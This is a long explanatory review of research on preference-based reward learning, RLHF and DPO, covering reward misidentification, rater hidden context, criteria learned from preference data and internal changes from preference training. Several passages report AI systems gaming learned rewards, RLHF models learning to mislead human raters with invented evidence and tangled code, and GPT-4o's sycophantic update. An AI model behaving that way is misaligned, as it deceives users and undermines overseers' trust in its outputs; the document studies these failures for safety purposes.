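*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) systematically studies this problem in simulated robots. The paper uses "reward misidentification" to mean learning a reward that predicts held-out preference labels well but leads to bad behavior when a policy is optimized for it.

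The experiments used three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth on a spoon, and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward. The team used it to label pairs of runs, so the labels contained no human error, and then hid it from the learner. To get runs of varying quality, they replaced some of an expert policy's actions with random ones. Comparing every pair of 324 runs gave 52,326 labels. The reward model's inputs contained everything needed to work out the true reward.

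| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the failing policy scored higher than the successful one under the learned reward (277 versus 124 in Feeding), so poor reinforcement learning can't explain these failures.

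For the feeding robot, let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, in centimeters, with negative values in front of the face. The true reward falls with distance, so it contains the term −|d|. In front of the face, −|d| equals d, so ten centimeters away both are −10. Ten centimeters behind the mouth, −|d| is again −10 but d is +10. Most training runs approached from the front, and the reward model learned to reward an increase in d everywhere. The policy therefore moved the spoon toward the head and even behind it. A list of the features this reward model used would have looked sensible, because the spoon's position does matter to the task, but it would not have shown that the model used position incorrectly.

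Reacher failed differently. The reward model's inputs included distractor features, which have no bearing on the true reward but may correlate with it, such as joint rotation speed. In the training runs, faster rotation went with slightly higher reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The policy then folded its arm and spun it far faster than in any training run, which produced a large score despite the small weight. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors Tien and colleagues removed from the input. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the main error involved a feature that was relevant to the true reward.

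Itch Scratching still failed after the team removed the distractors, added data and enlarged the network. It improved sharply only when they supplied a ready-made signal for whether the robot had scratched. Scratching depends on a combination of contact, movement and force, and the reward model apparently learned simpler correlations first.

Hiding a relevant feature from the reward model also hurt performance. In one comparison on the Feeding task, the policy succeeded 97 percent of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4 percent when it couldn't. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food, so that information was needed only to learn the reward.

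A reward model's validation accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained on it. In experiments with simulated rater errors, some reward models with 99.5 percent accuracy on validation pairs led to worse policies than others with 98.5 percent. The validation pairs came from the same kind of runs as the training pairs, but optimization took the policy to states that neither set contained.

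These were small networks trained from scratch, so the success rates don't apply to language models. With the larger datasets, the learned reward did roughly match the true one in HalfCheetah, a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. Increasing the number of labels from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6 to 60 percent in Feeding, but only from 0 to 1 percent in Itch Scratching.

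### Remedies tested since

Tien and colleagues tried two fixes. First, they penalized the policy for straying from the states in the reward model's training data, which is similar in spirit to the KL penalty in language-model training. This made performance worse because the policy also learned to exploit errors in the penalty. Second, they collected new labels during training, as Christiano and colleagues had done. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the current policy, compared them with one another and with the old runs, and updated the reward model. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

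Choosing comparisons more carefully has shown some promise. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks with deliberate false clues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. The agent usually stops at the goal, so still water predicts success, but the water also settles if the agent stops anywhere else. The researchers ask for the comparisons that should most reduce the reward model's uncertainty and build a full ranking from the answers. In a task with lava to avoid, this raised the average return from 8.7 with standard training to 17.7, mainly because fewer runs learned to rely on the false clue. They ran only five repetitions per task and describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. On one of the six tasks, every method did badly.

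Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested whether more comparisons alone help. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and during training on each task the larger cube always had the same color. In a version that used camera images, a standard reward model's accuracy on picking up the larger cube was 83 percent with the training colors but 17 percent after the team swapped them, so the model relied mostly on color. In a version without images, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task improved the standard methods only marginally, whereas adding a reason to each choice helped considerably.

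Another approach is to construct the missing pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs in which an edit reverses one quality that matters and leaves the irrelevant ones unchanged. Moya and colleagues use ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in irrelevant ways. They choose the winner of each tie at random. In the accuracy and length example, a tie is two equally accurate answers of different lengths. If each wins half the time, w₂ must be 0, which leaves only (2, 0).

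Researchers fine-tuned a language model with 1 billion parameters to recommend hotels, using data in which seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, correlated with quality. They then tested it on data where the correlation was reversed. With 500 ties (pairs of equally good answers) picked at random, accuracy was 74.6 percent. With the 500 ties whose two answers the model scored most differently, it was 92.1 percent. On a second task, where the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis, the figures were 59.3 and 68.4 percent. But the researchers had planted these features and knew which ones to change. A developer with ordinary preference data first has to suspect that the model relies on an irrelevant feature, then change that feature without changing the quality of the answer.

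### With every comparison available

The failures so far depended heavily on which pairs the learner had seen. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked what would remain uncertain with unlimited data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They considered an agent that moves between states and collects a reward at each step. If two reward functions would generate exactly the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them, so they set out to find all the changes to a reward function that leave the data unchanged.

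In the most favorable case, a rater compares every possible stretch of behavior, down to single steps, and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. These comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur, but not the reward of impossible steps. This matters if the agent later works somewhere those steps can happen.

A rater who compares only complete runs from a starting state reveals less about the reward. Suppose a reward function gives a delivery robot 5 extra points for entering a corridor and takes 5 points away when it leaves. The total for every completed delivery is unchanged, so comparing complete deliveries can't reveal the added points. (When later rewards count for less, the two amounts must differ slightly to cancel out.) Skalse and colleagues prove that these comparisons can't detect such offsetting changes, known as potential shaping, or the reward for steps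 the robot can never reach. Potential shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but someone who read the learned reward step by step could wrongly conclude that the raters valued entering the corridor.

If a rater always chooses the better option, the data contain only a ranking. An inconsistent rater reveals more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, close calls go either way more often than clear ones, so the frequency of each choice also shows how much better one option is. That difference affects the trained policy. In the earlier example about the sky, raising the precise answer's reward from 3 to 10 would leave the ranking unchanged but, with β = 1, increase that answer's probability from 0.12 to 0.99.

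All this depends on raters choosing exactly as the learning method assumes, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. The theorems also concern only the scores, not how a network computes them.

### Raters with different needs

Real labels usually come from many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which seriously harms the students who need it.

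Suppose that mentioning the grant makes 80 percent of users 1 unit worse off each and the other 20 percent 10 units better off each. The average effect is 0.2 · 10 − 0.8 · 1 = +1.2, so the chatbot should mention it. But 80 percent of the labels favor leaving it out, and the Bradley–Terry model scores mentioning it about 1.4 points lower. If the minority gained only 1 unit each, the labels would be identical, but the average effect would be −0.6 and leaving it out would be right.

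Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Standard preference learning ranks options as the Borda count does, a voting rule that orders them by their average chance of beating the others. This ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the hidden differences affect all options in the same random way, but the Pell Grant case violates that condition. Because its results match those of a voting rule, raters can also have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters sometimes do.

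The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety training. A model trained only on helpfulness labels did so 52 percent of the time. One trained only on harmlessness labels did so 4 percent of the time but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both kinds of labels did so 25 percent of the time.

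To address this, they trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, which widens when the labels conflict. Judging answers by the lowest 1 percent of that range cut the rate to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent. A developer can tell from a wide range that the labels conflict, but not why.

### When rankings hide the best strategy

Rankings can mislead even when raters agree. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove a limit that applies even with one perfectly consistent rater and unlimited comparisons. They treat a pretrained model as a fixed set of strategies, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which request. They also assume that each answer has a numerical value and that the model can't tell some requests apart, so it must sometimes use the same strategy for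 different requests.

Here is a version of their example with three requests that look the same to the model. Each entry is the value of a strategy's answer.

| Strategy | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

On the first two requests the rater ranks A above C above B, and on Request 3 the order is B, C, A. With two points for each first place and one for each second, the Borda count gives A 4 points, C 3 and B 2. Standard RLHF therefore favors A, although C is worth more overall. If every value in C's row were 0.1 instead, the rankings would stay the same, but C's total would drop to 0.3 and A would be the best choice. A method that uses only rankings can't distinguish the two situations.

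The general theorem covers every pretrained model in this framework and every training method. When there are far more possible requests than the model can tell apart or has strategies for, there is some objective on which the best achievable model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. Comparisons can therefore miss even an approximately optimal solution. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't establish how often practical objectives are this unfavorable.

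The main dispute is whether raters' inconsistency can supply the missing information. It can if their choices follow the standard Bradley–Terry model. On Request 1, they would pick A over C 52 percent of the time when C is worth 0.9 and 71 percent when it is worth 0.1, so enough repeated choices would distinguish the two cases. Zhao and colleagues object that nobody can verify that raters follow this model exactly. They also prove that the limit remains under another natural rule, in which the chance of picking an answer is proportional to its value. Choices made under that rule reveal the ratio between the values of two answers to the same request, but not how much the request itself matters.

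They suggest that careful reasoning is a strategy like C. A model that often stops to check and revise its work wastes effort on most problems but avoids serious mistakes on some. To test how such answers fare in comparisons, they took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one with this kind of backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro rated the pairs and preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. The experiment used a model's judgments rather than people's and didn't train anything on them, so it supports the explanation but doesn't measure how much reasoning ability a model would lose by training on such labels.

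A few numerical ratings would largely solve the problem in theory. A known voting method keeps the loss within a constant factor, and the number of ratings it uses grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. The ratings would have to reflect the true value of an answer, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to collect such ratings.

### What raters expect the model to do

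A choice can also depend on what the rater thinks the model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. A rater who expects flawless driving picks the cliff road, and one who expects mistakes picks the detour. Both may want a quick trip without a crash, but a reward model trained on the detour choice could still learn that slow driving is good in itself.

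To see whether this happens with real people, the researchers showed participants pairs of videos of a simulated car. The car drove legally in both videos, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Before choosing, one group had watched the car drive well, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had seen no video. The analysis covered 46 people in each group and included only choices made with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and the group without a video didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

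A simulation tested how a rater's mistaken beliefs can affect an agent's return. The agent had to cross a grid with cliffs and took random actions with a fixed probability, which the simulated rater could be wrong about. When the agent never acted randomly, labels based on the correct belief led to an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 when the rater assumed random actions half the time. When the agent did act randomly half the time, the correct belief led to −7.4, and the belief that it never acted randomly led to −8.5. But when the agent acted randomly 10 percent of the time, the mistaken belief that it never did led to a higher return (3.1) than the correct belief (1.5).

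Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the model's known limitations, or regularly showing them what the current version does. The examples have to be representative, because misleading ones would shift the labels just as easily.

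## Which criteria do models pick up from preference data?

In most of those experiments, researchers knew the right criterion in advance because they had written the reward or planted the false clue themselves. With preference data for chatbots, they have to infer the criteria from the answers and the choices between them. They can examine the labels, the reward models, and the policy, and the same criterion can carry a different weight in each.

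### Reading criteria from the labels

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find features in the preference data itself. The older approach was to pick a feature, such as length or politeness, and check whether raters favored it, which misses any criterion nobody thought to test. They studied seven datasets and report most fully on five: LMArena, a public website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers; HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness labels; PRISM and Community Alignment, which contain conversations about values; and Reddit data, in which upvotes on comments count as preferences.

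The first of the method's three steps does not use the raters' choices. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the researchers subtract the second answer's list from the first's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each difference using only a few of the features it learns. It learns 32 features per dataset, and about four are active in a typical pair. A positive value means the first answer has more of the feature, and a negative value means the second does.

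In the second step, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what separates the answers, for example "uses emojis". Another model is given only this description and, in each of 300 other pairs, marks which answer fits it better. The researchers keep the description if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

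Only the third step uses the choices. For each feature, the researchers fit

P(a ≻ b) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

where z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. If β is −0.37, for instance, raising the feature by one standard deviation turns an even chance of winning into 41 percent. Including ℓ keeps a general liking for long answers from inflating the weight on, say, headings.

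On the five main datasets, the readable features achieved on average 67 percent of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93 percent for LMArena but only 30 percent for HH-RLHF, so the HH-RLHF list omits most of what a reward model can learn from those labels. The lists also leave out accuracy almost entirely. Movva and colleagues removed math, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness.

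Some Community Alignment raters wrote down their reasons, which the method never used. A language model judged that 60 percent of these reasons matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33 percent for four inactive features picked at random. This is decent support, though people are not always good at explaining their own choices.

As in the example of accuracy and length, labels can reveal a preference only if the paired answers differ in the relevant way. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instructions but generated the answers differently. PRISM sampled from 21 models, and its answers differ mostly in tone and in whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as practical steps versus changes in mindset. Developers can check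 whether answers differ in the relevant way before they pay for labels.

The table shows some of the preferences that raters expressed. Each number is how much a feature changes an answer's predicted chance of winning, at equal length.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
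| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Raters prefer direct answers and structured formatting in almost every dataset, but most other preferences vary by dataset. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be chosen on Reddit and LMArena and less likely on HH-RLHF. Raters for HH-RLHF preferred answers that turned down unethical requests, while the strongest preference on LMArena was against refusals. Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs behind this preference and found that one answer correctly refused a toxic request, the other often complied, and raters overwhelmingly chose the less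 safe answer. Developers commonly mix such datasets, so a model may train on contradictory signals about when to refuse.

An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, uses a language model to propose the principles behind a set of choices. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, it missed the LMArena preference for unsafe answers. Their own method identifies only correlations, and they don't claim that the features it finds caused anyone's choice.

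### From a slight tilt to a consistent preference

Reward models don't simply copy the weight that raters give each criterion. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four public reward models.

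Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 percent of the time. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than 50 percent of the time. The presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, meaning that people mildly disliked the exaggerated versions while the reward model clearly favored them.

The training data for these reward models offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was labeled the better one 54.4 percent of the time. For list formatting, the rate was 65.5 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 54.4 percent corresponds to a score lead of 0.18 points, which other differences between two ordinary answers would usually outweigh. Almost nothing else differs in the rewritten pairs, so even a small bonus for jargon can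 decide every comparison.

The researchers' main measure records only which version scores higher, not by how much, so it can't show that the reward models weight jargon heavily. But even a small weight could matter in training, as it did for the robot arm that learned to spin.

People disliked jargon when it was isolated, which suggests that its small advantage in the training data came from something that accompanied it, such as expertise. But Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that isolating a feature also makes it more noticeable, so raters may have judged the jargon more harshly than they would in an ordinary pair of responses.

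The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 41 percent of the pairs. General-purpose language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. A developer who replaces human raters with such judges may therefore add a bias toward flattery that the raters didn't have. The test covered only single questions in English, and flattery may work differently over a long conversation.

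### What a policy uses to satisfy the labels

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) looked for criteria in the policy by restricting what training could change. They froze two of Google's assistant models, Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B, and trained only an adapter, a small network that raises or lowers internal features at layer 12. A feature is a pattern of activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) that corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as "dashes" or "legal terminology". Public sparse autoencoders for these models translate activations into thousands of features, each with a short description.

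At each token, the adapter reads the activations x and computes a number for every feature i:

uᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

vᵢ = sign(uᵢ) · max(|uᵢ| − τᵢ, 0)

The adapter learns wᵢ, bᵢ and the threshold τᵢ, and its output vᵢ is the amount by which it raises or lowers the feature. With a threshold of 0.5, a uᵢ of 0.3 changes nothing, 0.8 raises the feature by 0.3, and −0.8 lowers it by 0.3. A penalty on the size of the changes keeps most of them at zero. The adapter steered an average of 95 features per token in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B model. The autoencoder turns these changes back into activations, and the rest of the network runs as usual.

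Training used SimPO, a DPO-like method that needs no reference model, on a version of UltraFeedback in which a reward model had scored the answers. The results are therefore about that reward model's preferences at least as much as any person's.

Another language model sorted the features into groups by their descriptions. The "style" group covered punctuation, lists, headings and length, and the "alignment" group covered concepts such as honesty, ethics, safety and flattery. Ferrao and colleagues then switched off the adapter's changes to one group at a time and measured how much the training loss rose.

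| | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss without changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Loss without changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Effect per style feature, relative to an alignment feature | 37 times | nearly 6 times |

When one of the researchers labeled a sample of 300 descriptions per category by hand, only about half of the features that the language model had classified as alignment-related were. If all the wrongly sorted features had no effect, the ratios would fall to about 22 and 3. Style would still have the larger effect, but the difference would no longer be dramatic in the larger model. The groups also overlap in what they do. Switching off both in the 9B model raised the loss by 1.64, well above the 0.96 sum of their separate effects, so style's share of the total effect can't be stated exactly.

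A second experiment by Ferrao and colleagues weakens the idea that preference training needs style features. They trained new adapters that couldn't use those features. The 9B adapter still reached a loss of 2.62, close to the original 2.46, while the 2B adapter reached only 3.90. So the larger model could fit the labels nearly as well using other features. This is expected if the labels are consistent with more than one criterion, and it means the first adapter's reliance on style was one of several possible solutions.

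The adapter may also not represent ordinary fine-tuning well. Ferrao and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, its effect equals an input-dependent change to a later layer's weights. But the proof doesn't show that ordinary training would choose the same features. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, the 9B model's score fell from 76 percent to 0 with the adapter, while a public version of the same model, fully fine-tuned with SimPO, scored 78 percent.

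The 9B model also got worse at open-ended writing. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers, dropped from 34.7 to 0.2 percent, and some of its output ran words together without spaces. Blocking the adapter from changing style features brought the win rate back only to 5.6 percent. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extremes because SimPO has no KL penalty. On the 2B model, the adapter's effect was closer to that of ordinary training. Full fine-tuning lowered that model's math score from 53 to 4 percent, and the adapter lowered it to 7 percent.

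The adapter shows that a model can satisfy much of this preference data through presentation. It is weaker evidence about which criteria a normally trained model learns, especially at 9B parameters. It works only through a fixed list of features at one layer, so it can't reveal a concept that develops during training or a computation elsewhere in the network.

### When approval stands in for quality

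Errors in a long argument are harder for raters to see than formatting, so training on approval may reward answers that hide their errors well. In the best-known test of this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another of the same size to write programs. The reward for question answering came from either a reward model made for the task or a general one based on LMArena comparisons. The reward for programming was based on passing the two easiest tests, which stood in for the few simple tests that people tend to write.

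Raters had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, or ten minutes for a program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after the models were trained, depending on the setup, although correctness barely improved. Among questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent with the task-specific reward and from 47 to 70 percent with the general one. In programming it rose from 30 to 48 percent. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' own tests.

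These numbers need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind them and found that it cut the passages from about 5,000 tokens on average to fewer than 500. They estimate that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage, so they couldn't check an answer against it and could judge only how good the argument sounded. The feeding robot's reward model had a similar problem because it couldn't observe the food.

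Chandna and colleagues reran the setup that used the general reward model, but restored the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two setups, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The experiment by Wen and colleagues remains good evidence of what happens when a reward model can't check correctness, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens in a competent training run.

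A less controlled example comes from a deployed product. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

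Automated tests and trials with a small number of users looked good before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' approval. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking releases over behavior problems, even when user trials look good.

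OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. Thumbs ratings also judge one answer at a time, whereas standard RLHF uses comparisons between answers. The research literature has a similar gap. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which some kinds of sycophancy grew after RLHF, possibly because raters favor agreeable answers, but notes that evaluations that show where sycophancy appears don't identify its cause.

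### Preferences that raters hold and accidents of the data

A developer who finds an unwanted criterion in the data needs to know whether raters actually hold it, because the wrong remedy can make the problem worse. The two largest negative numbers in the earlier table illustrate this. Community Alignment raters marked down answers that emphasized sustainability, though 75 percent described themselves as politically center or left. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. Raters were apparently objecting to a digression, but a reward model could learn to penalize the topic everywhere, even where it is relevant, as in advice on insulating a house.

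The remedy is to collect questions where sustainability matters, which the data lacks. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, and reversing the existing ones would reward the digressions.

On LMArena, by contrast, raters seem to have actually preferred answers that comply with harmful requests. New labels from the same people would show the same preference, so a developer who wants a safe model has to overrule them. Movva and colleagues did this by reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. They trained one small reward model on the original data and another on the altered data, then tested both on the safety questions in the benchmark RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25 percent. Accuracy was 8.9 percent with the original data and 46.2 percent with the altered data, with no significant loss in other areas.

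Training on the original labels had thus led the reward model to favor unsafe answers far more often than chance. Training on the altered labels removed much of this preference, but the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Movva and colleagues tested only the reward model, so it remains unknown how much safer a chatbot trained with it would be.

Some genuine preferences vary between raters. Community Alignment raters on average preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues learned a separate weight on this feature for each rater from up to 16 conversations, which slightly improved predictions of that rater's other choices. Adjusting only for formatting also avoids tailoring the model's politics to each user.

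Developers often can't tell from the choices alone whether people value a feature or just chose answers that happened to have it. Asking people to compare answers that differ only in that feature helps. This matters because training a reward model against a feature it doesn't overvalue can increase its disagreement with people. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the preferred answer beat a version of the rejected one with the feature exaggerated. Disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, which reward models had favored much more than people did. But it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for list formatting, where the models had already matched people's preferences, and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery, which the models had chosen slightly less often than people.

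## What changes inside a model trained on preferences?

Most of the evidence so far concerns what models write and how they score answers. Training on preferences also changes the computation that produces those answers, but the labels don't determine how. The training objectives of DPO and RLHF both depend on the policy only through the probabilities it gives to answers. Two mechanisms that produce the same probabilities on the training requests therefore do equally well on these objectives, even with more labels on those requests.

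Training can favor one way of reaching an answer over another, even when both produce the same answers. It adjusts each weight according to that weight's effect on the loss (the gradient), which depends on the rest of the network, so two models that answer identically can change in different ways.

Suppose a model's score for an insult as the next word is

score = m · v + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀₀

Here m is the activity of one neuron, v is how strongly that activity promotes the insult, and the c's are contributions from 100 other neurons, all zero at first. Model A has m = 2 and v = 2, and Model B has m = 20 and v = 0.2, so both give the insult a score of 4. Training has to lower that score to 1. For simplicity, training takes a single step and can change v and the c's but not m. Plain gradient descent changes each number in proportion to its effect on the score, so v changes m times as much as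 each c.

| Model and optimizer | v before | v after | Share of the drop that comes from v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, plain gradient descent | 2 | 1.94 | 4% |
| Model B, plain gradient descent | 0.2 | 0.08 | 80% |
| Model B, steps of equal size | 0.2 | 0.175 | 17% |

The last row uses an optimizer that moves every number equally far, roughly as the optimizer Adam does on its first step. All three results have a score of 1, so their loss is the same. But Model A keeps its insult neuron almost intact and cancels the effect with 100 tiny changes elsewhere, while Model B under plain gradient descent mostly weakens the neuron. On a request that made the neuron twice as active, the insult would score 4.9 in Model A and 2.6 in this version of Model B.

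Some theoretical results describe the direction in which preference labels push a model's activations. For a choice between two possible next words, *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that the gap between their log probabilities is a linear function of the network's final activations. The gradient therefore pushes those activations along a single line. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) treats one training step on a preference loss as equivalent to adding a vector to the activations at each layer. Both results are idealized, because real answers contain many words and real training changes weights that many requests share. They also don't determine which weights change, because many combinations of weight changes could move the activations in the same direction.

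Trained networks do differ like this in practice. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 small networks that had learned to tell, without error, whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even. To find out which units carried the answer, the team copied the activations of a few units from one input into the network's run on another, then checked whether the output followed the copied values. Two units were enough in ten networks, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. The paper also examined language models that shared a training recipe and differed only in their random seed. On a test of working out who receives something in a sentence, these models were about 99 percent accurate or better, but some relied on two attention heads (components that carry information between words) and others on three. None of this involved preference training,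 but it confirms that equally accurate models can use different mechanisms.

### What DPO does to toxic language

Toxicity is the best-studied example of how preference training changes a model internally. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model, less toxic and then looked for what had changed inside it.

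To recognize toxicity in the model's activations, the researchers first trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from activations, on about 560,000 online comments labeled toxic or not. It classified 94 percent of held-out comments correctly. The probe defines a direction in the activations, and it rates a text as more toxic the further the text's activations lie along that direction. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about toxicity, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers subtracted the direction from the model's activations as it wrote. On prompts meant to provoke toxic replies, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245, which is good evidence that the direction affects what the model writes.

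They then searched for neurons that push the activations in this direction. Each layer of GPT-2 contains a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which adds

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

to the activations. Each v is a vector stored in the model's weights, and each m is the activity of the corresponding neuron on the current text. Some of the vectors closest to the toxic direction promoted swear words and insults.

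DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, using about 6,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, GPT-2 wrote one answer normally and the other while an algorithm steered it toward text the probe classified as toxic. DPO treated the normal answer as the preferred one, without people comparing the two.

This training left the toxic vectors and nearly all of the model's other weights almost unchanged. But the toxic neurons became less active, because small changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the activations that kept these neurons from switching on. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the model's toxic capabilities and doesn't remove them. They extended this conclusion to Llama 2 7B in the conference version of the paper.

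Later work showed that the toxic neurons were only a small part of the explanation. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, applied the same kind of training to four models. They used activation patching, which replaces selected activations in a model with values from another run or model. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons closest to the toxic direction to their average activity after DPO. If those neurons explained the whole effect, the patched model would produce as little toxic text as the DPO model.

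| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | With 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | With all toxicity-reducing neurons patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

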